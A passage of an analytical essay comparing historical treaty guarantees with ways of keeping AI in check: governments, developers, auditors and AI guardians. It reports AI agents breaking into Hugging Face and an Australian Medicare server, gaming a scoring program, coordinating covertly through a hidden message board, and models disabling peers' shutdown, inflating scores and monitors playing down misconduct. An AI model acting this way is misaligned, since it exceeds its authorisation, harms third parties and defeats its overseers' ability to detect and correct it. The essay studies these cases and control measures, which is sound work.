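The EU's AI Act meets more of the five conditions than most historical guarantees did, but its promise is narrower. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A company that expected to gain more from being first than from selling in Europe could leave, and a developer can train a dangerous model elsewhere without offering it to Europeans. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes.

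### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche suggests that such a channel might help if AI agents from one country got into sensitive systems in the other, since it is unclear how the first country's government could show that it had not ordered an attack.

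An incident channel is a form of monitoring. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. This arrangement would not commit either government to prevent or punish anything.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must always stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because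 an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person gave the order or merely approved a machine's choice.

Trump gave no details of his "joint guardrails" and has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

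American chip policy also worked against such a treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The draft agreement would use access to chips to reward compliance. If China expects to lose that access whatever it does, it has less reason to keep a promise about AI, just as Iran had less reason to comply once the United States restored its sanctions.

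## AI developers as guardians

Governments learn about many dangers in AI systems only from the companies that build them. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

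Unlike any outside guarantor, a developer can read the records of what its system did, test the system before anyone else uses it, and stop training it at any time. In the enforcement condition, p × (S + R) > C, the developer's chance of success, p, is close to 1 as long as the AI is weak enough to switch off. But the developer also earns money from the system and may be held responsible for harm it does.

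### A guarantor that owns the obligor

If a developer acts as guardian, the AI is the obligor, the public is the beneficiary and the developer is the guarantor. But the developer is hardly a third party, since it makes, owns and sells the obligor. The nearest historical case is Greece, which could have prevented the 1974 coup in Cyprus more easily than any other guarantor because Greek officers led it. Developers have a milder conflict of interest. They want their systems to behave well and not break into other people's computers, but they also want to sell them soon.

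Parent companies often guarantee their subsidiaries' bank loans. The guarantee is useful to the bank because it can sue the parent company if the loan isn't repaid. The public has no comparable right to enforce an AI company's safety policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer therefore promises both to control the AI, as a guarantor, and to develop it carefully, as an obligor. The compliance condition, m × e × L > G, applies to the developer's own conduct under the second promise, where G is the revenue and the lead over rivals that it gains by cutting corners. The developer also strongly influences m, the chance of detection, because it often decides whether anyone else finds out that it cut corners.

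### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and required stronger precautions at each level. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not take adequate precautions before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

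Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also cited a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the public may end up with a more dangerous system, so a developer's argument for continuing because its rivals will is not merely self-serving. But every developer with a close rival can make the same argument, much as Derby said that no guarantor of Luxembourg had to act unless the others did.

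How much a developer loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do. Suppose its stake and reputation together are worth 5 and it can certainly stop its own training. If it loses 1 for each week it pauses while its rivals carry on, it will pause for just under five weeks. If the rivals pause too, and it loses only 0.25 a week, it will pause for almost twenty. Anthropic has asked for an arrangement of this kind, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It probably included "lawful" because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

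Anthropic replaced the pledge mainly with disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. The company had revised the policy another four times by 8 July, according to its changelog. A developer can rewrite its safety policy without asking the people it protects, whereas under Vattel's rules the parties to a treaty could change it only together.

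The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the policy change, so nobody should now be relying on the old promise by mistake.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI delayed a larger training run until 28 August, when it had put stricter security requirements in place. Many other jobs involving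 Astra had to wait until they met the new standard, OpenAI wrote in August.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them for several weeks. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop.

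In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on American government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

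These decisions had commercial drawbacks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors dislike delays. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Some of this disruption was unrelated to the summer's incidents, because Gizmodo dates the reassignments from early April, around the time Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public.

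The pauses are still weak evidence of what a developer would do if much more money were at stake. Most of them lasted weeks and covered only part of the company's work. On the day OpenAI announced the first one, its chief scientist spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The incidents were also embarrassing and could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so the companies had reasons of their own to stop. A harder test would be a very profitable model that only its developer knew was dangerous.

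The written policies explain little of this behaviour. Anthropic paused some training about six months after dropping its pledge. Axios noted that in mid-August the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI's policy did require it to slow work on Astra, but the company decided to do so less than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much the policy contributed.

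### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how a developer handled a breach that nobody else had noticed. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

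The agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. They told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

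The notice came 83 days after the breach. (TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* gives 84, probably because it counts from the American date.) OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it.

A reporting law would have shortened only the second delay, because for the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, although it had the records. If the law had required notice within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard in mid-August, still eight weeks after the breach. Shortening the first delay would have required better monitoring while the agent was running. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had since added monitoring that lets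 staff stop training if a model goes online when it should not.

The 29-day delay looks more like carelessness than concealment. A company trying to hide a breach would not have emailed the victim, and the released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would make the news public before they were ready. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Altman admitted to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI had problems with its procedures. But OpenAI alone decided when and how to tell Australia. Companies still have complete discretion over whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

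OpenAI will probably face no legal penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access broke no current law and that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and it will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing harm. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting rules and does not create a duty to report. Legislation is due in 2027.

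Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from reporting. Suppose a company loses 4 if it reports a breach and 10 if it hides the breach and outsiders discover it. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, the average loss from hiding is 3, so the company hides the breach. If the law cuts the loss after a prompt report to 2, reporting becomes the better choice. Australia expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. Better detection by outsiders would have a similar effect, since a 0.5 chance of discovery would raise the average loss from hiding to 5, more than the 4 lost by reporting.

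### Evaluators and auditors

Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed or has not disclosed. In September Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents that were apparently OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times reported it. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on the websites of two other federal departments and five states, though it could not tie all of it to OpenAI. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might have been able to determine whose agents they were.

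That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Much depends on who pays the evaluators, because one who needs the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Pollution control offers good evidence on how to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement. For about half the factories in their experiment, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the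 factories polluted less. The arrangement may work less well for AI developers, because an AI's tendency to misbehave is harder to measure than smoke, and Gujarat had a regulator that could punish the factories.

Some AI evaluators already avoid taking money from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by donations and has said it accepts no payment from these companies, though it has used their free computing credits. It still needs a company's permission to see anything that is not public.

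Evaluators' access matters as much. The Medicare breach happened during an internal test, so an evaluator who examined only finished models would have missed it. An evaluator with access to the same records as OpenAI's staff could have told Australia in August, but might not have found the breach any sooner than the staff did.

An evaluator also needs someone who can act on a warning. A company that has invited evaluators in can ignore them or ask them to leave. The Australian inquiry therefore recommended in October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The experts would then report to a body with legal powers. The inquiry also called for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, but a company that disliked the terms could train its models in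 another country.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 left more to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". If the companies choose and pay the auditors, as they do for their financial accounts, they will have the same hold over the auditors that Gujarat's factories had over theirs. The board committee can act on what an auditor finds, but it is part of the company being audited. The accord is closer to an assurance than to a guarantee, because nobody undertook to force companies to comply.

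Illinois has an audit law, which should be harder to escape than a pledge. But an audit is only as strict as the standard the auditor applies, and the companies have had a large part in writing the standards. GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California and New York. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them amend it if they publish their reasons. In 2025, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause, so an auditor checking the company against that policy could have examined whether it was prepared to do so. A year later the pledge was gone, and the company could have passed an audit against the new version without being prepared to pause.

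A legislature could write the standard itself, though its members know much less about the systems than the developers do. State AI laws also may not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

Outside evaluators would also be limited by the weaknesses of the available tests. After its summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", meaning behaviour so far from what its developers intended. An outsider who had run the same checks would probably have approved the same models. Anthropic has since added tests that target such behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

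## Other AI systems as guardians

Outside evaluators struggled to assess the AI systems of 2026, and a superintelligent AI would be far harder for them to understand. Another AI might understand it and notice breaches that no person would recognise. The guardian AI could also respond within seconds and perhaps do the obligor real damage, so it might raise every factor in the expected penalty, m × e × L.

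But a guardian this capable would also be stronger than the people it protected. They could rely on it only under four conditions.

- It wants them protected, because it cares about them or because it gains something by protecting them.
- It is independent of the AI it guards against.
- It is strong enough to stop that AI or make a breach costly.
- People understand it well enough to tell whether the other conditions hold.

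The last condition was easier to meet with human guarantors. Britain's interest in Belgium was clear from a map, but an AI's goals cannot be inferred from geography.

Some proposals would train an AI to protect people, relying mainly on its goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would instead build a system with no goals, which would only assess other AIs and warn about them. Another hope is that several rival AIs would hold one another back even if none of them cared about people.

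### An AI trained to protect people

If developers could give an AI the goal of protecting people and enough power to do it, both its stake, S, and its chance of success, p, would be high. One objection is that developers who could do this reliably could give the same goal to every powerful AI, so nobody would need a guardian.

A guardian could still be a useful backup if training sometimes failed. Suppose it fails for about one system in ten. If the guardian's failures were independent of the obligor's, both would fail about once in a hundred. But if half of the failures came from a flaw in a training method that both systems shared, both would fail about once in twenty. The guardian would therefore protect people much better if a different developer built it by a different method.

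People would also want to be able to dismiss a guardian that behaved badly. If they could do so immediately, the AI it was guarding against would only have to trick them into dismissing it. But a guardian that could refuse dismissal would rule over them, even if it did so kindly. Dismissal could require the agreement of several separate bodies, followed by a delay of some weeks in which any of them could withdraw its agreement, but a superintelligent AI might be able to deceive them all for that long.

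Vattel held that a guarantor may not step in unasked. An AI guardian that followed this rule could not impose its own idea of what was good for people, but it would also have to wait for them to notice a breach.

### A monitor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause various harms, and block it if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. Researchers could also use the Scientist AI to help build more capable AI without handing that work to agents.

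A system with no goals has no reason to side with the AI it is assessing, or to rule people. Keeping a system free of goals takes some care, because a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by influencing events. For example, publishing its forecast of a bank run may cause one. Bengio and his colleagues therefore suggest a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. They also suggest asking the system only about hypothetical situations, such as one in which nobody had seen its answer.

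People could still turn such a system into part of an agent just by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and carrying out its answers.

Small risks also add up. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just under the limit has about a 63 per cent chance of causing one. The guardrail would have to judge whole plans rather than single actions, and agents could hide a plan by dividing it among many copies of themselves.

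A system that only warned people would mainly raise m, the chance of detection, and detection did little to protect the Armenians or Rwanda's Tutsi. A guardrail would do better because it would block an action without waiting for anyone to decide, so e would be close to 1. But this holds only for agents that can act only through the guardrail. It would not constrain an agent whose owner had not installed it, or one that had found a way around it.

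People could check the system's estimates of common harms, such as software failures, against what actually happened. They could not do the same for a one-in-a-million estimate that a superintelligent AI will seize power, because they have no record of such events.

### Rivals that need not care

Several AIs of similar strength might protect people without meaning to. Each would lose if another became dominant, so each would have a reason to stop the others from seizing what people own. Britain protected Belgium partly for a similar reason.

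Rival AIs could protect people only if they stayed roughly equal, remained rivals, and each preferred leaving people alone to dividing up people's property. Russia, Prussia and Austria chose to divide Poland rather than leave it alone. In Thompson's model, competition between AIs protects people only while people can switch between AIs and the AIs don't collude. The AIs' independence from one another is therefore especially important to the proposal, and the evidence on it from 2026 is not encouraging.

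Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested how AI models behave when another model faces shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, acted to protect the other one, although nobody had given it that goal. The models made deliberate errors, changed settings to disable the shutdown, pretended to share their users' aims and copied out the files that make up a model. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also lists inflated scores, which are especially relevant here because a monitor's main job is to judge other systems honestly.

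The researchers staged these situations. In one, described by Toback (2026) in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to take a server out of service. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes the shutdown is real.

The reasons for the behaviour are also unclear. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model that disliked harming any agent might be reluctant to shut down a dangerous AI, but it might be reluctant to harm people too, whereas solidarity among AIs would give people no such protection.

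### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems cooperated on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and was supposed to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one of them began using the store as a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. By 13 July about 1,200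 agents had used the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answer to any task, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it. Many then looked for ways to fool the program, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused to take part. According to the *Brief independent investigation*, it had concluded that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets.

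Human guarantors often leave the work to one another, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that these agents did not free-ride. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest, and others pressed agents whose budgets were nearly gone to take such risks. A coalition of AIs that cooperated this willingly to protect people would be a far better guarantor than the governments that failed to defend Srebrenica, but a coalition that wanted to harm people would also benefit from such cooperation.

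The incident is weaker evidence about how rivals would behave. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all trying to fool the same scoring program, so they had little to compete over. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training taught them to collaborate in certain cases, and some agents may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

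It does show that keeping AI systems apart is hard. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, but they found one another through a tool for installing software. A guardian and the AI it was watching might also find a channel that their developers had overlooked.

Cotra considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company within about six months. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. If so, a monitor with a different task might have had no reason to join them. But METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and a different task might not remove that inclination.

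The investigators had to use AI as a monitor themselves, because they had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the copy summarising this did not make clear that it was malicious. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Poor judgement may explain these errors as well as loyalty does, but a monitor that plays down misconduct by the systems it watches is unreliable either way.

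### Rights as a reason to keep the courts

AI systems might have more reason to protect people if they had something of their own to lose. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs as capable as people should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI has goals somewhat different from their own will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would also do little good by itself, because the AI would know that people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

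In their model, people and AIs get 6,000 between them if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts add small trades worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than it could by attacking.

| | The AI attacks | The AI trades |
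|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People trade** | people 0, AI 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people or AIs put on later gains, and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 300 in total. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. An AI that traded every day could stay below that limit while discounting the future by about 20 per cent a year, but one that traded once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06 per cent a year.

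Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should choose peace only if it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough.

The argument matters for guardians because AIs with property would need courts to protect it. Another AI that tried to seize people's property might destroy those courts, so AIs with property would have a reason to stop it. But this works only if the same courts protect both people and AIs. In 1879 Austria accepted Romania's evasion of its promise to the Jews because a separate treaty protected Austria's own Jewish subjects. AIs with their own institutions would be in Austria's position. The agents on the message board took only a few days to develop rules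 for vetoing one another's plans and a way to sign messages so that others could verify the sender. The rules were crude, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails once AIs have no use for human labour. They think trade could continue if the resource AIs lack is one that people do not need. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines and pay them with medical discoveries. An AI short of energy would do better to take the energy that people live on. They also warn that the incentives could break down if an AI coordinated easily with many copies of itself, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, so they oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce. They also oppose a right to self-improvement, because people's promises to respect AIs' other rights would be harder to believe if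 people expected AIs to become far more powerful quickly. Broad privacy rights would let AIs develop new abilities in secret, and people would find it harder to reach a compromise with an AI whose strength they could not judge.

They cite evidence that trade makes conflict less likely. In India, for example, Hindus and Muslims have clashed less in cities where they have long traded with each other. But one of their own footnotes describes a counterexample. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish origin, even though this made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portugal. The Inquisition kept what it took, so the country's losses did not restrain it.

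*From Slaves to Synths?* also raises the objection that law cannot bind anyone the state is too weak to compel. Salib and Goldstein reply that law still shapes how companies, judges and the police would treat AIs. That is a good reason to expect people to respect AI rights, but a weaker reason to expect a superintelligent AI to respect human rights.

### A settlement at human expense

Rival AIs could stop protecting people by agreeing to divide what people own. Suppose two equally strong AIs want resources worth 10 that belong to people, and buying what they need is worth 1 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning but loses 5 in the fight, so it can expect to gain nothing and does better by buying. If they divide the resources without fighting, each gets 5, which is more than it gains by buying. They will leave people alone only if neither trusts the other to stop at half.

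The commitment problem that made guarantees necessary in civil wars would thus help people here. AIs might solve it more easily than governments do, perhaps by inspecting each other's code or by jointly building a successor that both could check. Much simpler programs have learned to collude without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues let pricing programs compete in simulated markets, and the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them.

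Two AIs would find it harder to leave people out of a settlement if people could tip the balance between them. If each AI has a strength of 10 and people have a strength of 1, people's help would make either AI the stronger one, so each has a reason to offer them something. If the AIs have strengths of 15 and 10, people's help would not change which is stronger. The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could not tip the balance in 1772, partly because Russia had guaranteed the veto that kept it weak. The AIs might also begin their settlement by taking away whatever gave people influence.

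People would therefore need to control something that the AIs could not easily seize or replace, such as the factories that make chips. They would also need a say before any settlement took effect. Austria declared its dispute with Italy settled only after the South Tyrolean People's Party had accepted the result. Similarly, the law could treat an agreement between AIs as void until a human institution had approved it, and require the AIs to negotiate in language that people could follow. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context because they were written in a dense shorthand of names and abbreviations.

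Competition law suggests a way to uncover secret agreements. American authorities let the first cartel member who confesses avoid prosecution, so each member must worry that another will report the cartel. If AIs could own property, people could similarly reward the first AI to reveal a secret deal and fine the others. This might not work on copies of a single model if they put the group first as readily as some of the agents on the message board did.

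People would also need their own means of judging what the AIs were doing, since if they relied on one AI to explain its rivals' conduct, that AI could decide what they complained about. The Union of Poles in Germany similarly depended on the Polish foreign ministry, and the Union's petitions to the League Council stopped once Poland had reached an agreement with Hitler's government.
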